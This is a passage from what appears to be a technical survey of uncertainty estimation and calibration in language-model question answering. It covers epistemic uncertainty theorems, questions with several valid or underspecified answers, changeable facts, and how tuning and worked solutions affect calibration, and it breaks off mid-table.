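The entropy is a property of the question and would remain even for a perfect model. Researchers call it aleatoric uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero if the model's distribution matches the true one. Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as this divergence. With natural logarithms, the entropy and the divergence are both measured in units called nats.

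When only one answer *y*\* is correct, the entropy is zero and the divergence is −log *p*(*y*\*), which depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two theorems for this case, which explain why consistency methods work on ordinary benchmarks.

The first theorem concerns high entropy. If the entropy of the model's answers is at least *δ*, then

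$$\text{divergence} \geq -\log \alpha_\delta,$$

where *α<sub>δ</sub>* is the highest probability that any single answer can have at that entropy. With four possible answers and an entropy of at least 0.94, for example, no answer can have a probability above 0.7. The correct answer cannot have more than that either, so the divergence is at least 0.36. Widely scattered answers thus guarantee some ignorance.

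Low entropy allows no such guarantee for a single question, because a model can be confidently wrong. The second theorem therefore limits how often this happens. Let *γ<sub>δ</sub>* be the lowest probability that the top answer can have if entropy is at most *δ*, and *L* the model's average value of −log *p*(*y*\*) over all questions. Among questions with entropy *H*(*p*) of at most *δ*,

$$\Pr\bigl(\text{divergence} \leq -\log\gamma_\delta\bigr) \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{L}{-\log(1-\gamma_\delta)\,\Pr(H(p)\leq\delta)}.$$

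If the entropy is below about 0.2 nats, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95. When that answer is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most 0.05, so the loss on that question is at least 3 nats. A model with a low average loss *L* cannot make many such errors. If *L* is 0.3 nats and 80% of questions have entropy below 0.2, the top answer is correct on at least 87% of those questions.

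This guarantee requires a low average loss, which depends on the dataset as well as the model. With *L* at 2.4 instead of 0.3, the bound falls to zero. The theorem may therefore give no guarantee on benchmarks built from questions that models fail, even if every question has exactly one answer.

The first theorem fails when a question has several correct answers, because a model can spread its probability over different answers and still have zero divergence. Tomov and colleagues also prove that no score computed from *p* alone can recover the divergence. For any *p* over *K* possible answers, the divergence is zero if the true distribution equals *p*. But it is at least log *K* if the only correct answer is the one to which the model gives the least probability, because that probability is at most 1/*K*.

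A model that answers "ibuprofen" half the time and "acetaminophen" the other half may know that both drugs are correct answers, or it may be guessing between a correct and an incorrect one. Its answer distribution is the same in both cases, so any score computed from that distribution alone, including semantic entropy, is also the same.

Comparing several models does not solve the problem. If three models are each certain of a different answer, the usual formula for ensembles gives the highest possible estimate of their ignorance. But if all three answers are correct and equally frequent, the average of their predictions matches the true distribution exactly.

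The result applies only to scores computed solely from the answer distribution. Asking the model about each drug separately, as P(True) does, gives information that the distribution does not contain. The proof doesn't guarantee that this information will be accurate, and it was inaccurate on MACE.

### Experiments with answer frequencies

Testing the theory requires the true distribution *p*\*, which Tomov and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia. They rewrote questions from MAQA and AmbigQA to ask for one answer, searched for passages containing both a keyword from the question and a correct answer, and had a language model check that each passage stated the fact. For the princesses in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives frequencies of 0.67 and 0.33. They dropped any question with an answer that had no passages, which left 468 questions from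 MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reuses these sets under the names MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* and describes the counts as a measure of ambiguity independent of any model. This is correct, though the counts still depend on what people choose to write about.

The experiments test whether an uncertainty score ranks questions in the same order as the divergence. They use a concordance score, which works like AUROC but for a continuous target, and 0.5 again means chance. The table gives results for the base model Gemma 3 12B, except in the last row, which uses Gemma, Llama and Qwen models together.

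| Uncertainty score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Small network trained on hidden states | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Scores that work well on TriviaQA are close to chance on MAQA\*. They do somewhat better on AmbigQA\*, where many questions have one dominant answer. Two other counting methods that used larger collections of text gave similar results.

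For the most ambiguous questions, many uncertainty scores tended to be lower when the divergence was higher. If the true distribution is spread evenly over several answers, a model with low entropy must be far from it. On MAQA\*, the scores were again less reliable for larger models. The concordance of semantic entropy fell from 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.52 for the 27-billion-parameter version, while on TriviaQA it rose from 0.78 to 0.93. According to Tomov and colleagues, small models often scatter their answers because they lack knowledge of any correct one, so their entropy is still a sign of ignorance.

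### Correct answers or matching frequencies

A low concordance score shows that uncertainty scores fail to predict the model's divergence from the true frequencies. They may still predict errors, because a model can diverge from those frequencies and answer correctly every time.

Suppose a model asked for one princess in *Frozen* answers "Elsa" with probability 0.99 and "Anna" with 0.01. Both answers are correct, so the model is never wrong. Its divergence is nevertheless

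$$0.67\,\log\frac{0.67}{0.99} + 0.33\,\log\frac{0.33}{0.01} \approx 0.89 \text{ nats}.$$

Suppose another model answers "Elsa" with probability 0.335, "Anna" with 0.165 and "Olaf", which is wrong, with 0.5. Its divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats, so by this measure it has less epistemic uncertainty than the model that is always right, even though it is wrong half the time.

| Model | Elsa / Anna / Olaf | Accuracy | Divergence |
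|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the frequencies | 0.67 / 0.33 / 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Nearly always says Elsa | 0.99 / 0.01 / 0 | 100% | 0.89 |
| Nearly always says Anna | 0.01 / 0.99 / 0 | 100% | 2.45 |
| Often says Olaf | 0.335 / 0.165 / 0.5 | 50% | 0.69 |

Models that nearly always give one answer are common. Tomov and colleagues report that, in models trained to follow instructions, entropy collapsed to zero on most questions, including those with several correct answers. If a correct answer never appears in the 30 samples, they give it a probability of 0.01, because the divergence would otherwise be infinite. For a model that always gives the same correct answer, with true frequency *q*, the divergence is then about

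$$(1-q)\log 100 - H(p^*).$$

For a model that always says "Elsa", the divergence depends only on the frequencies in Wikipedia and the choice of 0.01. Using 0.001 instead would raise it from 0.89 to 1.65. Uncertainty scores are near zero for all questions that a model always answers the same way, so they cannot rank those questions, and some of the poor results for these models therefore come from the target. This explains less of the poor results for the base models, whose answers vary more but whose results on MAQA\* were also close to chance.

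Tomov and colleagues chose their target because a language model learns to reproduce the distribution of its training text, so an ideal model with unlimited data should match the frequencies in that text. They also cite evidence that models do better on facts that appear more often. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach this distribution, and a model trained further to give helpful answers has a different objective.

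The divergence can also reflect missing knowledge that correctness doesn't measure. A model that always answers "Elsa" may not have learned that Anna is also a princess, which would matter if the next question asked for both. But it may equally have learned both and still give only one, and the divergence is the same in either case.

A model's confidence should clearly match frequencies when only one outcome will occur and the available information does not settle which. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates such cases with exactly known probabilities. In one, a memo describes a paper under peer review that will be accepted with probability 0.86. A model that gives 0.99 is overconfident, because 14% of papers with that description are rejected. Elsa and Anna, by contrast, are both princesses, so their frequencies measure how often people write about them, not how likely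 either answer is to be correct.

Even where true probabilities exist, a low divergence requires more than calibration. Dai and colleagues point out that a model can be calibrated by giving the overall average for every case. If half the papers have a 90% chance of acceptance and half have 10%, a model that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its divergence is 0.37 nats.

In decision theory, the choice of standard depends on how errors are penalized. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, show that when each question has one right answer and a response is either right or wrong, the best response is the most probable answer. When the response is a probability distribution and the penalty is divergence, the best response is the average of the distributions that the model gives. A model that always says "Elsa" therefore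 follows the best policy for the first task but a poor one for the second.

Correctness is the better standard for the calibration of factual answers if the list of correct answers is complete. A user who asks for a headache drug wants to know whether the one named will help, not how often people mention it. By this standard, having several correct answers harms confidence estimates on MACE, but less than the results on MAQA\* suggest. Consistency was badly calibrated on questions with many answers, but its AUROC on the mixture was still 0.75.

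Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, also used uncertainty scores to predict whether answers were correct and found that the scores worked less well on questions with several plausible answers. They tested six scores with five models on AmbigQA, TriviaQA and a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. As semantic entropy rose, errors became much more common on questions with one plausible answer, but the error rate changed little on questions with several.

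To address this, they train one error predictor for each type of question and combine the predictors according to the estimated probability that a question has several answers. This improved the PRR of some scores by more than ten points on standard datasets. However, the method requires recognising questions with several answers, which is hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, the uncertainty scores identified them with an AUROC of only about 0.54, compared with 0.71 to 0.73 for the model's hidden states. Many of these questions have several answers because their wording is ambiguous, so the results do not isolate the effect that MACE measures.

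A more direct remedy is to give each answer its own probability of being correct. Agreement shares must sum to 1, so a higher share for one correct answer leaves less for another, even though both can be true. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann avoid this problem by treating each response as a set of answers. If the question is which ocean borders the United States, one response may name the Pacific and another both the Pacific and the Atlantic. Their method keeps every answer that appears in at least half of the responses. The share of responses that contain an answer could also serve as its confidence, and both oceans could then have a confidence near 1. This works only if the model gives every answer it can, so the prompt has to ask for all of them.

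## Questions that leave out needed information

A question is underspecified if a reader needs more context to know what it means. The title of Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, is a question from Natural Questions that does not specify the championship, the year, or what counts as rich. Models usually pick one interpretation and answer with more confidence than the wording justifies. Missing information therefore tends to cause overconfidence, whereas consistency methods tend to be underconfident when a question has several correct answers.

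### Missing details and several correct answers

A question can have several valid answers without being ambiguous. In *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) define a question as ambiguous if its valid answers cannot all be true under one reading. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because the answer is Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. "Where is the Colosseum?" can be answered with Rome, Italy or Europe, but it is not ambiguous because all three are true. By this test, 206 AmbigQA questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are clear. One of them asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its listed answers are a peak, a state and a country that describe the same place.

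The table shows three versions of one question. The middle version comes from the dataset built for *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), and the other two follow the same rules.

| Version | Question | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Which faction won the English Civil War? | The Parliamentarians |
| Several answers | Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. | The Parliamentarians or the Royalists |
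| Missing detail | Which faction won that civil war? | "Which war do you mean?" |

### How common missing details are

The best-known count comes from *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), in which trained crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions from Natural Questions. In the development set, 49% of the questions had one answer, 23% had two, 14% had three and 13% had four or more. In the test set, only 44% had one answer, probably because that set contains more hard questions.

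The missing information in many of these questions is easy to overlook. For example, "When did Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone movie come out?" could refer to the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the cinema release on 16 November. In a sample of 100 questions, 39% were unclear about which event they meant, 27% about a property (such as whether an episode count includes specials), 23% about which person or thing, and 13% about the time, with some questions falling into more than one category.

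The count depends on how thoroughly annotators look. Two workers who annotated the same question independently often listed different answers, with an average overlap (F1) of 61%. Huang and colleagues tested their classifier on two sets of questions. They left AmbigQA out of the larger set, partly because AmbigQA's annotators applied different thresholds for ambiguity. They included some AmbigQA questions in the smaller set, but only after checking them by hand.

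Huang and colleagues instead used a language model to label questions from four benchmarks. It marked 15.9% of questions as underspecified in TriviaQA and 53.4% in FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts. These shares are rough because the classifier's labels matched existing ones only 71–77% of the time. TriviaQA's low share is plausible, since quiz writers know the answer and try to write a question that identifies it, while people searching Google do not know the answer yet.

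Both models that Huang and colleagues tested did worse on the underspecified questions. When another model added the missing details, GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the reference answer rose from 37% to 57% on Natural Questions and from 76% to 84% on TriviaQA. The rewriting model could see the reference answers, so these gains are an upper bound. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) also argues that rewriting questions to be more specific cannot show how much error the missing information causes on the same question. Huang and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results show only that missing details lower accuracy.

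### The matched-triplet experiment

*Why Don't You Know?* tests uncertainty scores on matched versions of the same questions, which keeps subject and form roughly constant. The researchers began with 592 questions from MAQA, the set of questions with lists of correct answers. GPT-5 rewrote each question twice, once so that only one of the listed answers was correct and once so that any one of them would do. It then removed a key detail from the single-answer version, usually by replacing a name with a phrase such as "that region".

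Graduate students checked every question. They used Google to verify the answers to single-answer questions and rejected underspecified questions that had become too generic, such as "Who said this?". GPT-5 often removed too much or too little information, so they edited 218 of the underspecified questions, compared with 67 single-answer questions and 48 with several answers. After they dropped every triplet with a rejected question, 539 remained.

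Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 answered the questions. The researchers applied 16 methods of estimating confidence. Five use token probabilities, five use consistency, five combine the two, and one uses a second prompt to ask the model for its confidence. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched a person's on at least 98% of the sampled answers of each type.

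The table gives the PRR for some of the methods, averaged over the five models. A PRR of 0 means random rejection and 1 means ideal rejection. Semantic Density measures how much of the sampled answers' probability belongs to answers that are close in meaning to the model's main answer.

| Method | One answer | Several answers | One answer + missing detail | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
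| Agreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic Density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 methods did best on single-answer questions. Semantic Density and verbalised confidence were the top two on these questions, but their performance dropped the most when questions had several valid answers. Semantic Density did worse than semantic entropy in every setting except single-answer questions. The best method on a benchmark of clear questions with one answer may therefore not be the best choice for questions from real users.

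The underspecified questions appear only in mixtures because nearly every answer to them counts as wrong, so on their own they would provide almost no correct answers to rank against the wrong ones. GPT-4.1 got 28 single-answer questions wrong and answered all 539 underspecified ones, so underspecified questions account for 95% of its errors in the two-way mixture. Its score there depends almost entirely on whether its uncertainty is higher for underspecified questions than for single-answer questions it answers correctly.

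### Opposite effects on uncertainty

Questions with several valid answers and questions with missing details distort the uncertainty ranking in opposite ways. When several answers are valid, as on MACE, the model's probability and samples spread across them, so correct answers look like errors. When a detail is missing, the model tends to settle on one interpretation. Its samples then agree and its token probabilities stay high, so its answer gets a low uncertainty score even though it should have asked for clarification.

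Both effects appear in the uncertainty scores for Gemma 3 12B. Correct answers to questions with several valid answers had higher uncertainty than correct answers to single-answer questions, and their scores overlapped more with those of wrong answers. Answers to underspecified questions had lower uncertainty than wrong answers to clear questions.

The scores still contain some information about missing details. For GPT-4.1, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of 0.722 on single-answer questions and 0.729 after underspecified questions were mixed in. Almost all the errors in the mixture come from missing details, so an underspecified question had higher uncertainty than a correctly answered clear one in about 73% of pairs. Verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 on single-answer questions, but the results imply only about 0.65 for separating underspecified questions from correctly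 answered clear ones. GPT-4.1 was evidently much better at judging whether its answer fitted a clear question than at judging whether a question was clear.

PRR and AUROC measure discrimination, so the experiment does not show how large any calibration error is. The mechanisms suggest its direction, however. Confidence would be too low when a question has several valid answers and too high when it leaves out needed details. If a benchmark contains both kinds of question, these opposite errors can cancel in the ECE and hide the problem, as can also happen when easy and hard questions are mixed.

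### Differences between models

The averages hide large differences between models. Each cell in the table gives the PRR for single-answer questions, for questions with several answers, and for the mixture of single-answer and underspecified questions.

| Model | Semantic Density | Verbalised confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 / 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.20 / 0.33 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.59 / 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.34 / 0.42 |
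| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.47 / 0.49 / 0.32 | 0.57 / 0.40 / 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 / 0.32 / 0.44 | 0.76 / 0.08 / 0.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.61 / 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.86 / 0.30 / 0.31 |

Having several valid answers hurt the methods' performance most in the two strongest models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. In Llama 3.1 8B, 4 of the 16 methods did slightly better with several answers than with one, as did 7 in Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers suggest that small models may know only one of the valid answers and repeat it, which fits the results on MACE. When all three kinds of question were combined, though, every method did worse than on single-answer questions in every model.

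Verbalised confidence worked well for some models even when questions left out details. It was the best of the 16 methods on the two-way mixture for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.3 70B, but for GPT-4.1 it fell from first place to near the bottom. GPT-4.1's high starting value is imprecise because it is based on only 28 errors.

A smaller test covered two newer reasoning models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. Neither provides token probabilities, so the researchers tested only verbalised confidence and four consistency methods. All five again did best on single-answer questions. Counting the distinct meanings among GPT-5.6's samples gave a PRR of −0.03 on questions with several answers, slightly worse than random. Verbalised confidence was the best of the five on the two-way mixture for both models. Its PRR fell only from 0.63 to 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.48 to 0.39 for GPT-5.6, while the most reliable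 consistency methods fell by about 0.2 to 0.4. This suggests that asking a newer model for its confidence works better when questions may lack details, although two models from one company are limited evidence.

### What counts as a correct answer

*Why Don't You Know?* counts any definite answer to an underspecified question as wrong, even if it would be right on a reasonable reading. Only a request for clarification, a remark that the question is unclear or a refusal counts as correct. The models responded in one of these ways to between 0% and 3.5% of the questions. The prompt made such responses unlikely because it included instructions to answer in one sentence and "provide only the answer", so the low rate is weak evidence of how often the models would ask for clarification in ordinary conversation.

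The rule suits a system that can ask its user a question, but it is a severe test of factual confidence. The right confidence for every definite answer is zero, however well the model knows the facts. A more usual assumption is that the user has one reading in mind. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, write the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* as a sum over its possible readings *d*:

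$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(d \mid q)\,P(a \mid d).$$

Denotational uncertainty is doubt about what a question means, and epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the answer once the meaning is settled. If a question has two equally likely readings with different answers, and the model is 80% sure of its answer to one of them, its confidence in that answer should be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A model that ignores the other reading reports 0.8 instead.

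A hypothetical benchmark of 100 clear questions and 100 underspecified ones that each have two possible readings shows how much the grading rule matters. The model gives every answer 0.8 confidence and is right 80% of the time on the reading it answers.

| Underspecified answers that count as correct | Accuracy on underspecified questions | Overall accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
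| Those right on the intended reading | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Those right on any reading | 80% | 80% | 0 |

The answers and confidences are the same in every row. Under the most lenient rule, the low uncertainty counted as a failure in the triplet experiment would be appropriate. The results for questions with several valid answers would not change, because those questions are not underspecified. Benchmarks with one reference answer mostly follow the rule in the middle row, so some of the overconfidence on Natural Questions probably comes from models correctly answering a different reading of the question.

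However, lenient grading does not make ambiguous questions easy. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues accepted any listed answer, Qwen3-14B got 50% of the ambiguous AmbigQA questions right, compared with 55% of the clear ones.

### Adding an ambiguity signal

If an uncertainty score mixes doubt about the question with doubt about the answer, a separate estimate of ambiguity could help to interpret it. Staliūnaitė and colleagues use the estimated probability of ambiguity, *â*, to weight their two error predictors, *E<sub>u</sub>* for clear questions and *E<sub>a</sub>* for ambiguous ones:

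$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_u(x) + \hat{a}\,E_a(x),$$

where *x* contains the uncertainty scores. A high score then counts strongly towards an error if the question seems clear, and less if it seems ambiguous. In a simpler version, a single predictor's output shifts in proportion to *â*.

The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" shows the intended effect. Its listed answers include 256, the total number of levels, and 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The predictor put the chance of error at 73.8% using semantic entropy alone. Adding the ambiguity signal lowered that estimate to 0.0%, about the same as for a clear question on the number of lines in a sonnet. But the estimated probability of ambiguity was only 0.53 for Pac-Man and 0.44 for the sonnet, which hardly justifies certainty. The method improves the ranking of answers, but its outputs are not necessarily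 calibrated.

For Qwen3-14B, weighting the two predictors raised the PRR of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. When the predictor already had all six uncertainty scores, the gains were only 0.02 and 0.01. The estimated ambiguity helped semantic entropy more than the actual labels did, which gave 0.47 and 0.67, so part of the benefit probably comes from other information the estimate carries about errors rather than from recognising ambiguity.

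Grading also determines whether ambiguity should raise or lower confidence in an answer. Staliūnaitė and colleagues accept any plausible answer, so high uncertainty is a weaker sign of error when a question is ambiguous. If only a request for clarification counted as correct, ambiguity would be a reason to expect an error even when uncertainty is low. Their set of contested yes-or-no questions is an extreme case, because both "yes" and "no" count as correct when the evidence conflicts. Knowing which questions are contested is therefore almost enough to predict which answers will be marked correct, and using the actual labels for contested questions raised the PRR from 0.50 to 0.97.

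Ambiguity is hard to detect from a model's answers. Cole and colleagues tried to predict AmbigQA's labels from the sampled answers and other confidence scores of Google's PaLM. The best method was right 58% of the time, while labeling every question ambiguous would have been right 53% of the time. They had more success with a prompt that has the model write out a reading of the question before answering. The reading can then vary between samples, so agreement among the answers also reflects uncertainty about what the question means. They report that measuring agreement improved confidence estimates on clear questions and helped more on ambiguous ones. In the triplet experiment, where models did not write out a reading, simple agreement did worse than token probability on the mixture with missing details.

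A model's internal activations seem to contain a stronger signal that a question is vague. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, had GPT-4o make vague versions of clear medical questions by removing clinical details, using broader terms or adding mild contradictions. Four open-weight models were less accurate on the vague versions. A linear classifier could distinguish vague questions from clear ones using the models' activations before they began to answer, and a system that used the classifier to decide when to ask for clarification raised accuracy by 9.48% on average over the baselines. But GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions, so the classifier may partly detect its style. Questions that people leave vague by accident would be a harder test.

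### Answers that change over time

"Which city is hosting the next Winter Olympics?" is clear to anyone who knows the date. A model that receives only the text lacks the date, and its training data may end before the answer changed. The model should usually look up the answer, since the user has already said everything a person would need.

Such questions can cause overconfidence even when the model has memorized its training data perfectly. Suppose one in five answers on some topic changes each year and never changes back. Two years after the training data end, 0.8² = 64% of the answers still hold. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every answer from its training data is overconfident by 31 percentage points.

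Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, built EverGreenQA to study questions whose answers can change over time. It has 4,757 questions in seven languages, mostly from users of a chat assistant, and linguists labelled each answer as stable or changeable. The researchers compared these labels with two uncertainty scores based on token probabilities, using 400 questions, half of each kind. Across 11 models, the correlation between uncertainty and changeable answers was only 0.17 to 0.35. The researchers report a slightly stronger correlation in larger models, but the results are mixed. For Llama 3.1, the correlation was about 0.33 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.20 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

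Models recognise changeable answers much better when asked directly. Llama 3.1 70B reached an average F1 of 0.875 when asked whether an answer would stay the same, compared with 0.637 for random guessing. GPT-4o also seems to use whether an answer can change when deciding whether to search the web. Its decisions to search correlated at 0.66 or more with measures of whether the answer changes, but at no more than 0.36 with uncertainty scores. The low correlations with uncertainty therefore do not mean that models cannot tell which facts go out of date.

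Pletenev and colleagues trained a classifier on their data and found that 18% of the questions in Natural Questions were changeable, compared with 10% in HotpotQA and 6% in TriviaQA. Without access to documents, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 34% of the changeable questions in Natural Questions and 40% of the stable ones. In TriviaQA, the figures were 58% and 66%. Some of this gap comes from grading against out-of-date reference answers.

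Adding the estimated probability that a question's answer is stable to the uncertainty scores gave mixed results. Pletenev and colleagues emphasise that the best result in 16 of 18 comparisons used this signal, alone or in combination. But on Natural Questions, which had the largest share of questions with changeable answers, adding it lowered the best PRR from 0.60 to 0.59 and the best AUROC from 0.61 to 0.59. On TriviaQA, it raised one consistency method's PRR from 0.58 to 0.63 and lowered another's from 0.60 to 0.46. Knowing whether an answer is stable does not show whether the model got it right, because a stable answer can still be obscure and a changeable one may not have changed yet.

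## Recall, reasoning and answer options

A model can answer a trivia question from memory, but it usually has to work through a mathematics problem in several steps. On a multiple-choice question, it only has to pick the right answer from a list. These differences affect calibration even when every question is clear and has one correct answer. Base models are well calibrated when they answer directly, but instruction tuning and step-by-step answers often make calibration worse. Listing the answer options improves measured calibration mostly by raising accuracy, with little change in confidence.

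### Why a base model might be calibrated

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why a base model's answers should be calibrated at the level of meaning when the model learns only to predict the next token. Their consistency method samples 50 answers per question, groups them by meaning, and takes the largest group as the model's answer and that group's share of the samples as the confidence.

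Suppose that on some set of questions the largest class has a share of 70% but is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its training loss by making every answer in that class slightly less probable. Training minimises this loss, so it should already have made such an easy improvement.

To make this exact, let *q* be the probability of the largest class and *a* the share of questions on which that class is right. Multiply the probability of every answer in the class by *e<sup>τ</sup>* and rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. The average loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the reference text, changes by

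$$\Delta L(\tau) = \log\bigl(1 - q + q\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\,\tau.$$

At *τ* = 0 the slope of this curve is *q* − *a*. Because the curve is convex, the loss is lowest at *τ* = 0 exactly when this slope is zero. This happens when *q* = *a*, which is the definition of calibration. With *q* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.6, the best adjustment is *τ* = −0.44, which lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per question.

This equivalence is the only link in the argument that has a full proof. The table gives the whole chain.

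| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence lowers its loss | Proved |
| A base model has already made every loss-lowering adjustment that is easy to learn | Assumed, with a proof of a weaker, related result |
| The adjustment is easy to learn if the model knows how likely its answer is to fall in each class | Proved for representing the adjustment, not for learning it |
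| A base model is therefore calibrated if it can predict the class of its answer before writing it | Conjectured and tested by experiment |

The link between learning the adjustment and knowing the class needs some explanation, because a model writes tokens and cannot change the probability of a whole class directly. Let *g<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that the finished answer will belong to the largest class, given the tokens up to and including the *i*-th. The adjusted probability of that token is then

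$$\tilde p(z_i \mid z_{<i}) \;\propto\; p(z_i \mid z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g_i\bigr].$$

Suppose a model is 70% confident that the capital of France is Paris and needs the adjustment above. The token "Paris" determines the answer class, so its probability is multiplied by 0.64. "Rome" keeps its weight, and "It's", which leaves the answer open, is multiplied by 0.75. Because *τ* depends on *q*, the model can make this adjustment only if it can predict its final confidence from the start. That seems plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a long calculation, where the model has no final answer until it has done the work.

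The argument also assumes that the questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore do not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions. To be calibrated on several datasets at once, a model must be able to identify which dataset a question comes from. This was easy in their experiments because each prompt began with five example questions and answers from the same dataset.

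### Results on four datasets

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition level), along with TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The prompts asked for a short phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, a worked solution.

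| Model and type of answer | GSM8K | OpenMathInstruct | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, phrase or sentence | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Base, worked solution | Underconfident | Underconfident | Not tested | Not tested |
| Instruction-tuned, phrase or sentence | Mostly overconfident | Mostly overconfident | Mostly overconfident | Mostly overconfident |
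| Instruction-tuned, worked solution | Underconfident | Overconfident | Not tested | Not tested |

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with under a billion parameters. Their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy, a clear exception to the usual pattern of worse calibration on harder questions. This held even on SimpleQA, whose questions were selected because other models had failed them. When these models don't know a fact, their sampled answers evidently vary about as much as good calibration requires.

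Mathematics itself does not seem to cause the poor calibration either, since the same base models were calibrated on both mathematics sets when they had to answer immediately. On OpenMathInstruct, the base version of Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.03 for short answers, 0.02 for sentences and 0.20 for worked solutions.

Instruction tuning had a larger effect. The tuned version of Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.50 for sentences and 0.15 for worked solutions, so working through the problem improved its calibration. Its error for short answers was 0.95, which is possible only if the answers agreed almost completely and were almost all wrong. This extreme value may partly reflect how the software extracted the short answers.

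The type of tuning seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a version trained to imitate example answers, and a version trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, because imitation uses the same kind of loss as the original training and preference training does not. The theory gives no reason to expect good calibration after preference training, but it doesn't imply that such training must ruin calibration. A model can apparently still be fairly well calibrated afterward, since the answer frequencies of OpenAI's o1-preview on SimpleQA roughly matched its accuracy.

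A more direct test of the central conjecture used five Qwen2.5 base models, each with a small add-on. The add-on was trained on GSM8K to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where it succeeded, the model was well calibrated. It did worst for worked solutions, which were also the worst calibrated. The test needs no reference answers, since the add-on only predicts the model's output. But it gives just 15 data points on one dataset, and much of the correlation between the add-on's success and calibration comes from the contrast between worked solutions and direct answers.

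### Worked solutions and voting

The underconfidence on worked solutions arose because the most common final answer on GSM8K was almost always right but often fell well short of unanimous agreement among the samples.

Suppose 30 of 50 solutions to each problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers. The confidence is 0.6, but the most common answer is always right, so the model looks underconfident by 40 points. Yet 0.6 would be the right confidence for a single solution picked at random, which is right 60% of the time. The gap appears because the confidence describes the reliability of one solution, while the accuracy is measured on the most common answer among 50.

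Voting helps here because calculation errors vary between attempts and rarely lead to the same wrong number. It helps less when a model does not know a fact. If a base model gives its most common answer 60% of the time on each of many trivia questions, that answer is right for about 60% of the questions, and drawing more samples would not change this. The same agreement among samples can therefore imply different accuracies on recall and reasoning questions.

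### Free answers and listed options

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested the effect of answer options on nine models from 2024 and 2025. The questions came from SimpleQA, TriviaQA and FaVIQ, a set derived from information-seeking questions. Each model answered every question twice, first freely and then with four options, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 each time. GPT-4o mini wrote the three wrong options. The table gives accuracy and ECE for four of the models, with free-answer results before the arrow and results with options after it.

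| Model | SimpleQA | FaVIQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% / 0.45 → 73% / 0.04 | 56% / 0.32 → 81% / 0.04 | 90% / 0.07 → 96% / 0.08 |
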